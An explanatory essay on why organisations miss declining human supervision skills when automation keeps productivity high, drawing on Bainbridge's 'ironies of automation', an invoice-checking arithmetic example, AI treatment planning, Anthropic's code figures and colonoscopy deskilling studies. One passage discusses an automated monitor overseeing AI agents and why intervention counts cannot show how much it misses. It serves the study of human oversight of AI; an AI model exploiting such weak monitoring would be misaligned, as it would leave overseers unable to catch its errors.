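# Why organisations fail to notice declining supervision skills when productivity stays high

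## What supervising an automated process requires

When an organisation automates a task, it usually keeps people on to check the output and step in when the automation fails. Automation here means any machine or software, including AI, that does work a person used to do, and supervisors are the people who oversee it, whatever their job titles. Researchers have worried since at least the early 1980s that supervising automation weakens the skills needed to do it well. Output, speed and cost can all improve while those skills decline, so the organisation has little reason to look for the decline.

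An accountant who files tax reports compiled by software is a supervisor of this kind. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, interviewed several at a firm in Northern Europe that had come to depend on its software more than its managers realised. Their job was to account for clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machinery. These assets lose value on a schedule, and a company may record one figure for the loss in its books and another for tax. The firm's software tracked the difference from year to year. This tracking is necessary because a mismatch that builds up over several years is hard to trace to its source. An accountant entered the purchase prices and chose a depreciation method, and the program calculated the figures and produced a report that looked like the tax office's form. The accountant remained legally responsible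 for the report.

### Noticing, diagnosing and correcting

Supervision competence is the ability to notice when automation is wrong, work out why, and correct it or take over. If the tax rules for one class of machinery change and an accountant's program keeps applying the old rate, she must first notice that a figure on the form looks wrong. Then she has to find the cause, since a mistyped purchase price and an outdated rule can produce the same odd total, but only the outdated rule will affect other clients' reports. Finally, she has to override the figure or, if the program can't handle that class of asset, do the calculation herself.

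A person can have one of the skills needed to supervise an automated process without having the others. An accountant who notices an odd figure but cannot explain it will fix one client's form and send out forty more with the same error. If the accountant can explain the error but has forgotten how to do the calculation, they cannot correct the figure in time for the filing deadline.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight of AI in much the same way. It treats monitoring as signal detection, which means telling a meaningful cue from noise. The cue has to be available, and the overseer has to spot it and interpret it correctly. Availability depends on the system, whatever the overseer's skill. If the software hides the depreciation rate it used, even an expert accountant cannot see that the rate is out of date. The paper also separates detecting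 errors from handover, where a person takes over because the AI has failed or reached its limits. Handover draws on the ability to produce a result, while detecting errors draws on the ability to judge one, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats as a separate skill called "verification competence".

Some accounts of supervision include more than this. Sheridan's model of supervisory control, which grew out of work on autopilots and industrial robots, has five stages, which are plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers direct AI coding agents, programs that plan and write software largely on their own. They identified seven stages, including reviewing the agent's code and fixing it by hand. Good planning presumably leaves a supervisor with fewer errors to catch, but it is a separate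 ability from catching them, because a developer can write excellent instructions and then approve a bad result.

### Output, unaided performance, attention and authority

An accountant can send out a correct report without understanding it if the software got it right. Her output is therefore a poor guide to her competence, and so is her workload. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who work with AI coding agents, in which 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding, and half of all respondents reported both. Surveys of this sort record how hard the checking feels but do not measure how well people do it.

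Unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task with the automation switched off, is more closely related to supervision competence. Someone who takes over from a failed machine has to perform unaided, usually in bad conditions. But a person can do the task well alone and still supervise badly. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) points to clinicians who had reached the right judgement by themselves and abandoned it after an AI system gave them wrong advice. A person can also supervise well but perform less well alone, like an editor who would be slow to draft a contract but quick to spot a missing clause. Testing people with the automation off therefore measures only part of supervision competence. Testing them with it on is also limited, because one measurement cannot show whether they are gaining or losing skill by working that way, as Gan and Gan (2026) point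 out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*.

People can also perform badly without losing their competence. A radiologist at the end of a night shift may miss a bleed that she would have caught at nine in the morning. She still knows how to read a scan, but her attention has lapsed and will recover once she sleeps.

Authority is the easiest of these to write into a procedure. The European Union's AI Act obliges organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan observe that the Act does not specify how those people are to stay competent once AI does the routine work. An organisation can quickly give someone the power to stop a machine, but naming a reviewer shows only that it has granted that power. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the same point about AI agents in *AI Agents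 Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that the presence of an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight.

### Three reviewers and one wrong report

Imagine that the faulty machinery figure reaches three different accountants, and all three sign the form.

One supervisor has twenty years' experience, but the software has been right for so long that she stopped reading its reports some time ago. She would find an error in ten minutes if she were given the client's records and a spreadsheet. She still has the skill to supervise the software, but it protects nobody because she no longer checks the reports.

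The second joined last year. He reads every line, compares the totals and ticks each box on the checklist, but he cannot tell the wrong figure from the others. More time would not help him, nor would a reminder to be careful, since he already is.

The third knows the tax rules as well as the first and wants to check the reports, but she has two hundred to clear by Friday. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, she has the skill and the willingness, but intervention is not feasible. She needs fewer reports or more hours. Sending her on a course would make things slightly worse, because it would take up time she needs for checking.

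Anyone looking only at the signed forms would see three identical failures, or three identical successes in a month when the software made no mistakes. Gan and Gan draw a related distinction between an expert who has not followed the current situation, a reviewer who defers to the tool and a reviewer whose competence has deteriorated. One of these conditions can also turn into another. If the experienced accountant leaves the reports unread for another five years, she may need more than ten minutes to find the error, or may not be able to find it at all.

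### Skill decay, never-skilling and complacency

Skill decay, which medical writers usually call deskilling, is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. The remedy is to bring back the practice that automation displaced. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes this as the most straightforward intervention in principle. It also calls deskilling the most visible of the harms it considers, because a person's results drop on assessments they used to pass. However, that drop is visible only if someone repeats the assessment with the machine switched off.

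Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because automation did the work from the start. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits this and related terms to Berzin and Topol. A refresher course won't fix the problem, because the person never learned the skill. They need to learn the task from the beginning, by doing it and finding out where they went wrong. Two of the accountants whom Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed had joined around the time the software arrived, and never learned the finer points as deeply as a longer-serving colleague. The clinical paper notes that even a doctor with long general experience may know little or nothing about a particular presentation, and is effectively a trainee when dealing with it. It also lists the risk of mis-skilling, in which people learn the machine's mistakes as if they were sound practice.

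Complacency is checking automation less than the task requires because it has been reliable. Checking less is not always complacent, since it can be a sensible use of time when the machine is very reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This suggests changing the design of the job, either by reducing the number of competing tasks or by adding a checking step that nobody can complete without looking. Teaching a complacent expert more tax law would not address the competition for attention. A related problem is automation bias, in which people follow a tool's wrong advice or miss what it fails to flag. Gan and Gan read the same review as showing that experts are susceptible to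 this bias too and that training and instructions have not prevented it.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of how automation undermines the people who supervise it is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It deals mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) recounts that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station had prompted calls to remove fallible operators from such systems altogether. Bainbridge argued that this would make matters worse.

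She argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable automates whatever he can, and the operator does whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to check that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, take over or call someone more experienced.

An operator who takes over from an automated process has to control it manually. Experienced operators can move a process from one level to another with few adjustments and a smooth change in output, whereas inexperienced operators make the output oscillate around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when, so a once-experienced operator who has since only watched the process may now be an inexperienced one. If the process responds oddly to his adjustment, he also cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or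 he made the adjustment badly.

Diagnosis requires knowledge of the process, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge adds that this knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so people mostly don't retain classroom teaching without practical exercises. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to build up this picture, but an operator who must intervene in a hurry doesn't have that time.

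Monitoring an automated process is harder than it seems. Laboratory studies have found that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for no more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can monitor the process instead, but someone then has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The operator also has to judge whether the automatic system is doing the job well, even though the company bought it because it does the job better than the operator. Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected system failures better while controlling a system by hand than while monitoring an automated one.

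An operator's skill matters most when something breaks. A process that needs manual take-over is probably behaving abnormally, so the operator on duty needs more skill than usual, despite having had less practice.

Bainbridge also gives a reason why a plant might run for years without trouble. The first people to supervise a new automatic system are often those who used to run the process by hand. She reports a concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. If so, the early record of an automated process makes it look better than it is, because that record partly reflects the training people got from running the process by hand. The same pattern appears in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), for which the AI company Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. One senior engineer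 mainly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned by doing software engineering "the hard way". The engineer thought someone more junior would need to make a deliberate effort to keep learning.

Her last irony is that the most successful systems, those that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. Gan and Gan have since built a mathematical model with this property. In their numerical illustration, the organisation with the most informative automated checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for the organisation with the least informative one. But the first organisation keeps up no routine practice, and when its checker first fails, its people catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the other. Gan and Gan chose the model's parameters, so these figures show that the irony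 is coherent, but not how large it is in any real firm.

Bainbridge's argument has limits, some of which she identified herself. Operators stay in practice through their normal work if alarms are frequent, and nobody has to take over if the plant can shut itself down simply and cheaply. Her paper also relies on other people's studies, many of them of operators and pilots, and the loss of fine physical timing has no obvious counterpart in accounting or programming. In those fields, her argument depends only on diagnosis and monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues think it still applies to AI agents, whose users approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention.

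Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that losing a skill does no harm once technology has made it obsolete, but causes trouble where people remain accountable for work they no longer understand. One engineer was less concerned, telling Anthropic that their skills were certainly atrophying but could come back if they ever needed them. Another objected that people who worry about getting rusty assume programming will return to what it was. These objections are strong for a task where nobody relies on a person to catch the errors, but weak for the accountant who signs the form.

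### From lost skill to unnoticed loss

Bainbridge explains how supervision skills decline. Whether an organisation notices depends on what it measures, and most measure productivity through output, speed or cost, in units such as cases closed per hour. Together, her account and this focus on productivity give an argument in five steps.

1. Routine results depend mainly on the machine.
2. Supervision competence declines, or never forms, when the machine does the work.
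3. Cases that need supervision competence are rare.
4. Organisations act on the frequent results they measure.
5. So the loss goes unnoticed until a rare case or the machine's removal exposes it, unless someone tests competence directly.

The second step matters most, since without a decline there is nothing to miss, and it could be true of pilots but not of programmers. The third step fails wherever a machine errs often enough to keep its supervisors in practice, an exception Bainbridge herself makes for plants with frequent alarms. The word "unnoticed" in the fifth step can also be challenged. In Gan and Gan's model, managers foresee the loss of skill and accept it, because practice is expensive and a good checker makes it less worthwhile. On an ordinary day, such a firm's productivity figures would look the same as those of a firm whose managers were unaware of the loss.

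## What productivity metrics record and what they leave out

Suppose a company uses software to process 10,000 supplier invoices a month, and its employees supervise the software by checking each invoice before the company pays it. The machine error rate, written e, is the share of items the automation gets wrong before anyone checks them. The catch rate, written c, is the share of those errors that supervisors detect. An escaped error is one that supervisors miss and that reaches a customer, a patient, the public or, in this case, a supplier. These two rates make it possible to test the first step of the argument, that routine results depend mainly on the machine.

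### How many errors escape

If supervisors catch a share c of the errors, they miss a share 1 − c. The share of all items that go out wrong is therefore:

escaped-error rate = e × (1 − c)

In January the software gets 200 of 10,000 invoices wrong, or 2%. The supervisors catch 80% of these errors, so they correct 160 and miss 40. By December the company has installed a better version that gets 0.5% wrong, or 50 invoices, but the supervisors now catch only 40% of the errors. They correct 20 and miss 30. A manager who tracks wrong payments would see 25% fewer than in January, although the supervisors' catch rate has halved.

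The following March the company takes on foreign suppliers whose invoices are unlike any the software has processed, and the machine error rate returns to 2%. The supervisors, still catching 40% of errors, correct 80 invoices and miss 120. They missed 40 in January, when the software made the same number of errors.

| Month | e | c | Machine errors | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2% | 80% | 200 | 160 | 40 |
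| December | 0.5% | 40% | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| March | 2% | 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 |

Better software can make up for a large loss of skill. The supervisors missed 20% of errors in January and 60% in December, but the software made a quarter as many errors in December, so fewer went undetected. If the software's error rate fell to 0.4%, the company could stop checking and still have 40 wrong invoices a month, the same number as in January.

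The first step of the argument holds in this example. In January the software alone got 98% of the invoices right, and the supervisors raised that to 99.6%. In December they raised it from 99.5% to 99.7%, and even flawless supervisors could have added only half a percentage point.

### Why corrections and defects are weak evidence of skill

The company also records how many errors its supervisors corrected, but that number, e × c × 10,000, again depends on both rates. The 20 corrections in December could come from software that gets 0.5% of invoices wrong and supervisors who catch 40% of the errors, or from software that gets 0.25% wrong and supervisors who catch 80%. A manager who assumes that supervisors catch almost everything would conclude that the software gets about 0.2% of invoices wrong, which is less than half the true rate.

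If the company knew about every escaped error, it could calculate December's catch rate by dividing the 20 errors caught by the 50 made. But it learns of an escaped error only if someone reports it, and an overpaid supplier may keep quiet. Suppose one in six escaped errors is reported. The company would then estimate a catch rate of about 96% in January and 80% in December. It would see a decline, but 80% would still look respectable, even though supervisors caught only 40% of the errors in December.

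Ed Frederici, chief technology officer of the software company Appfire, proposes using results like these to check programmers' skills. He argues in IT Brew's *How to prevent skill atrophy in the age of AI-assisted coding* that a rise in someone's defect rate or security incidents means they have begun to lose their ability. Such a rise is worth investigating, but in the invoice example defects fall while the supervisors are getting worse and rise only when the foreign invoices arrive. Defects can also rise when nobody has lost skill, because the machine is making more errors or the company is producing more.

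A lower catch rate doesn't prove that anyone has lost skill either. Suppose 150 of January's 200 errors were obvious, such as a misplaced decimal point, and 50 were subtle. The supervisors caught 140 of the obvious errors and 20 of the subtle ones, for a total of 160, or 80%. The new version of the software then stops making obvious errors. In December the supervisors again catch 20 of 50 subtle errors, so their catch rate falls to 40% although their skill hasn't changed. The company could distinguish this from a real decline only by comparing catch rates on errors of the same difficulty.

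### Faster checking

A loss of skill can also improve a productivity metric directly. If supervisors spend two minutes checking each invoice instead of six, checking 10,000 invoices a month takes about 333 hours instead of 1,000. The company would report the same saving whether the supervisors had found a quicker way to check or finished sooner because they no longer knew what to look for.

If the catch rate stays at 80% when checking time is cut from six minutes to two, the other four minutes were wasted. If it falls to 40%, the company is saving time by letting more errors through. At December's machine error rate, 20 more errors escape each month, so the company saves about 33 hours for each additional error. That could be worthwhile if the errors are easy to fix. In March, the lower catch rate lets through 80 more errors, and the company saves only about 8 hours for each.

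These sums assume that the supervisors would catch 80% again if they went back to spending six minutes. A supervisor who has stopped paying attention might, but one who has lost the skill would spend the extra four minutes looking at an error without recognising it. A manager who approves the faster pace in December may therefore be unable to restore the 80% rate by reversing the decision in March.

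### A year of AI-assisted cancer treatment

Radiation oncologists treat cancer by aiming radiation at a tumour while sparing the healthy organs around it. Dosimetrists work out how much radiation each part of the body should receive, and develop the treatment plan with doctors and medical physicists. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) studied the first year in which a hospital system with five sites in North America used a commercial AI tool, given the pseudonym RadPlan, to draft these plans. The study included 42 people: 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

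Planning became 15% faster, the plans improved slightly, and staff said they felt more confident. One administrator called the numbers "gold". But a dosimetrist who normally drew up three or four candidate plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's suggestion. She told the researchers she might be skipping some of her usual tinkering. Her plans stayed within acceptable limits and no errors occurred. She may have dropped work that was no longer useful, or work that would occasionally have produced a better plan, and either would make planning faster.

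After about six months, vague unease turned into more definite complaints. By month nine, at least three dosimetrists admitted that they were slower and less skilled at planning by hand than a year earlier. One said she would struggle to keep up with her cases if the hospital took RadPlan away. When a physicist argued for time to practise manual planning, an administrator doubted that anyone could win support for this while planning was 15% faster.

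Staff relied on RadPlan to different degrees. A senior oncologist ignored its plan in a difficult case with unusual anatomy. Even sceptical staff thought it rational to trust the tool on simple tumours. One participant made at least one plan a week without it. A physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. The researchers were more worried about less experienced staff, some of whom trusted the tool even in complex cases.

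The study took place in a single hospital system and had no comparison group. Most of its evidence about skill is what people told the researchers. The exception is an informal workshop exercise in which a couple of dosimetrists made a plan without AI and took longer than they used to. The paper gives no times for this exercise or for any similar test before RadPlan arrived, so we can't tell how much slower they had become. Researchers have measured performance more directly in colonoscopy and coding.

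Ehsan and colleagues also changed the tool during the year, after staff raised concerns, by adding a display that showed which staff had made or altered a decision about a plan, when, and why. Participants said this made them less inclined to follow the AI blindly, so the study doesn't show what happens when a hospital leaves such a tool unchanged. One team used the display's records to argue against a staff cut, which gave its members a reason to stress how much the hospital still needed them. An oncologist on that team reported catching 23 violations of dose limits in a month that the AI had missed. This shows that people were still catching errors, but not what share they caught, because 23 could be nearly all of the AI's errors or a small fraction of them.

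The study is good evidence that planning can get faster while planners believe they are losing skill. It is much weaker evidence about how much skill they lost, and it didn't measure how many of the tool's errors they missed.

### Code output at Anthropic

Software companies keep unusually detailed records of what their staff produce. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the company's AI system, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. From July to September, the average daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 figure. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the filing doesn't define a contribution or make clear how much of Claude's code goes into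 use without a person editing it.

These figures measure the amount of code and who wrote it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity because it measured quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, used the eightfold figure to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The estimate assumes that an average line of code is as good as it was before 2025. If engineers were letting more errors through, that assumption could be wrong without any change in the amount of code.

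In a study Anthropic published in December 2025, the 132 staff surveyed reported that Claude made them 50% more productive on average. The study describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it. One employee was more worried about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to code alone. Another described a solution from Claude that looked clever but was dangerous in a way only an experienced engineer would recognise.

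More than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work, so most were still checking much of it. But their answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to volunteer. The survey also dates from August 2025, before most of the increase in code output. By May 2026, one employee had not written any code for about five months.

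Neither the filing's code figures nor the staff study measures what share of Claude's mistakes engineers catch or how well they find bugs without Claude. The code figures therefore don't prove that supervision is working, nor does the study prove that it is failing.

Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's code works. In June it reported that staff had been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often for a year. But the number of corrections depends on e × c, as with the invoices, so it falls if Claude makes fewer mistakes or if staff notice a smaller share of them. Fewer mistakes probably explain much of the decline, because AI models' scores on programming tests with known answers also rose steeply, but the number of corrections alone cannot rule out that staff lost some skill too.

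In September Anthropic began publishing figures on how well it oversees its AI agents, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of the agents' decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. About 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. These figures count interventions, so they don't show whether the monitor blocks very little because the agents behave well or because it misses most of what they do wrong.

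Other software companies often measure less than this. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written code as thoroughly as code written by people. Inc. Russia adds that 30% of respondents said their companies tracked their AI tools' use of tokens, the units by which AI firms bill. Only 22% said their companies tracked defects found after release, which a company must do to compare 40 escaped errors with 30.

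A study by the Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton counts against the first step of the argument. It covered coding agents at 700 software companies up to March 2026. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that companies using the agents produced 30% more code but did not complete significantly more software. The average time to review and merge a change rose from about seven days to ten and a half. AI carried out only 10.8% of the reviews, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, and the number of issues resolved stayed flat.

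Human reviewers at these companies limited how much software got finished. They also had more code to review than before, which may have kept them in practice. A company would have seen a large gain if it counted lines of code, but almost none if it counted resolved issues. The first step therefore holds best where a company counts what the machine produces and checking rarely delays the work.

### When a lost skill is obsolete

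The decline in supervision skills may not matter, because people lose skills whenever a better tool appears. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies that found calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. If the error rate, e, keeps falling, a company will eventually pay people to look for errors that rarely occur.

Checking can even make the results worse, because supervisors also make mistakes, which the escaped-error formula ignores. In December the software got 9,950 invoices right. If the supervisors wrongly changed just one in 500 of those, they would introduce about 20 errors, as many as they removed, and 333 hours of work would not reduce the total. In January they could have wrongly changed as many as one in 61 before they added more errors than they removed. Supervisors therefore have to be more careful about overruling the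 software as it improves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone, although most of the experiments used simpler systems than today's.

A second machine might also check better than people do. If it caught 90% of January's 200 errors, only 20 would escape, half as many as with human supervisors. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them before release. Because the analysis covered only bugs that skilled engineers had missed, it shows that the reviewer can add to human checking, but not whether it would also find the bugs that people catch.

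An automated checker is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. In the survey Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code the same agents had written. If the software that prepares a tax report and the software that checks it both use last year's depreciation rate, the checker may catch 90% of ordinary errors but miss every error caused by the outdated rate.

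Many people have lost the ability to write in cursive without much harm. Someone who types all day may barely be able to write it, but nobody relies on their cursive to catch a keyboard's mistakes. If the keyboard breaks, they notice at once and can print by hand or borrow another. A historian who reads old letters still needs cursive, but a society can train a few historians without making everyone else practise.

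The accountant who signs a client's tax report is in a different position because she remains legally liable for it. A law can require a signature from someone who adds nothing, so her liability doesn't prove that her check is useful. If the software and an independent checker were more reliable than she is, it would make sense to move the liability to the companies that sell them. Until that happens, she is liable for errors she can't find, and her clients may believe that a competent person has looked at their figures.

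A low average error rate offers little reassurance, because one outdated rule can spoil many clients' reports at once. The accountant may no longer need to calculate depreciation quickly by hand, but she still needs to recognise a wrong figure and explain it to the tax office.

A doctor who is less accurate than the AI is a harder case. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a test on 304 difficult published cases in which an AI system made the right diagnosis at least 80% of the time. The 21 physicians in the comparison, generalists working without search engines or colleagues, averaged 20%. If such a doctor has the same information as the AI and simply disagrees with it, overruling it will usually harm the patient, so her skill may well be obsolete as a check on these diagnoses.

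However, the overall scores don't show whether she can catch the AI's errors. That depends on how well she does on the cases it gets wrong, and whether she can tell which cases those are. She may also have information the AI lacks. Ehsan and colleagues give the example of foreign patients whose visas limit which treatments they can have, a restriction an AI planning tool may have no record of. A doctor who knows about the visa can correct a system that is much better at diagnosis than she is. The hospital also needs a plan for when the system goes down. It could send a patient with a slow, rare disease elsewhere, but somebody on site has to be able to treat an emergency.

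The objection holds when removing the person's check would not make results worse, on unfamiliar cases as well as routine ones, and when the work can safely wait or someone else can take over if the machine stops. An organisation can establish this only with cases where it knows the right answer. A year with very few corrections is not enough, because supervisors who had stopped noticing errors would also make few corrections.

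## Evidence on whether supervisory skill declines

The second step of the argument is that supervisory skill declines, or never forms, when the machine does the work. Researchers have hardly ever run the obvious test, which is to measure what share of a machine's errors people catch before and after they rely on it for a few years. Most measure unaided performance instead, and a few measure effort. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors had an accepted measure of their performance before AI arrived.

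### Colonoscopy in Poland

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera along the bowel to look for polyps, small growths on its wall. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the endoscopist removes them. The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. A higher rate goes with fewer cancers later on. The rate doesn't measure the share of adenomas found, because many patients have none and nobody knows how many the endoscopist missed in the others. The AI tools analyse the camera's video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

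Four centres in Poland introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 as part of a randomised trial. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The comparison left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the tool's introduction, while the doctors got used to it. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

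| Colonoscopies | Total | With an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |
| Afterwards, all | 1,382 | 331 | 24.0% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about a fifth, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Even with the AI on, doctors in the Polish study found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant. A manager tracking the overall detection rate would have seen it fall from 28.4% to 24.0%. The study is therefore evidence about the second step of the argument, but it is not an example of good results hiding a decline.

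A manager looking at other numbers could still have missed the fall. Comparing AI days with non-AI days after the tool arrived would have shown a gain of 2.9 points, which looks like a benefit of the tool. The number of patients with an adenoma also rose, from 226 to 331, because the centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. The extra colonoscopies had little to do with AI. The centres had more appointments for other patients because Poland had suspended its national screening programme.

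Elsewhere these tools often raise detection. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports higher adenoma detection in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, many of them at US veterans' hospitals that had the tool. But Zhou's own hospital found no significant difference in a three-month trial and stopped using the tool.

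Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may overstate the gain from AI, because doctors who have got used to it might do worse than usual when they work without it in the comparison group. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used the AI tool before.

### What else could explain the fall

The patients before and after were different people. The later group included more men, in whom doctors find adenomas more often, but was also slightly younger, and doctors find adenomas less often in younger patients. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. However, they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the reason for the colonoscopy was missing for more than a third of the patients.

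The study also does not report withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back out. This is a serious gap because the number of procedures nearly doubled, and the endoscopists may have been rushing. Rushing would have led them to find fewer adenomas even if no AI tool had been installed.

Three months is a short time, too. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning that found no other direct evidence of deskilling, mentions seasonal variation as a possible explanation. Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The centre with the highest rate before AI, 39.7%, dropped by 12.1 points, while the two that began at around 22% dropped by less. An unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three, and the authors acknowledge that this could account for part of the pattern. However, the rate fell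 at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved.

None of the other outcomes got significantly worse. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that chance could explain. The average for advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06. The doctors found six cancers before and eight after. Perhaps the doctors were mainly missing less dangerous growths. But there were only about 40 or 50 advanced adenomas in each period, too few to rule out a moderate decline.

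Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably points out polyps, a doctor might spend less time scanning each frame and more time getting the camera into blind spots. This would be sensible while the tool is on, but would become unsafe if doctors didn't maintain their ability to work without it. The idea is plausible, but the Polish study has no data on where the doctors directed their attention. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

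### Longer studies in Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They then plotted a running total of the doctors' results, so that a lasting change in detection would appear as a bend in the line.

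Doctors' unaided detection of adenomas did not decline in this study. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced got better at finding them without it, and the others showed no significant change. Like the Polish study, it measured unaided performance while doctors were still using AI on other patients, but it ran for much longer.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the result, notes that it came from a single centre, that the research team included developers of the AI system, and that none of the endoscopists were beginners. The editorial contrasts the finding with the Polish one, which it wrongly says was worse among less experienced endoscopists. The Polish study included no inexperienced endoscopists.

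A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), makes a more damaging criticism. When the doctors in the Japanese study worked without AI, they found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the tool draws doctors' attention to trivial polyps, so they overlook serious ones. If so, the adenoma detection rate could hold steady or even rise while patients became less safe.

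This criticism is more relevant to supervision than the main result, because a doctor using the tool is supposed to notice what it fails to mark. It doesn't suggest that anyone lost skill, since doctors at the same centre found the serious growths in the rooms without AI. It is also unclear whether distraction was to blame. Invasive cancers are usually easier to see than tiny polyps, and because the study did not assign patients at random, the unaided group may have included more people with cancer despite the matching.

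*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examined how endoscopists in Norway performed after AI was taken away. Thirteen endoscopists at three clinics worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, performing 5,013 colonoscopies in all. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. The researchers recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway uses this measure as a stand-in for the adenoma detection rate because it doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

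The inexperienced doctors found such polyps in 31.9% of patients before AI was introduced, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% after it was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate after removal was no different from the rate before AI. The experienced doctors found them in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients over the same three periods. AI therefore helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, made no clear difference to the experienced doctors, and left neither group measurably better or worse at working without it.

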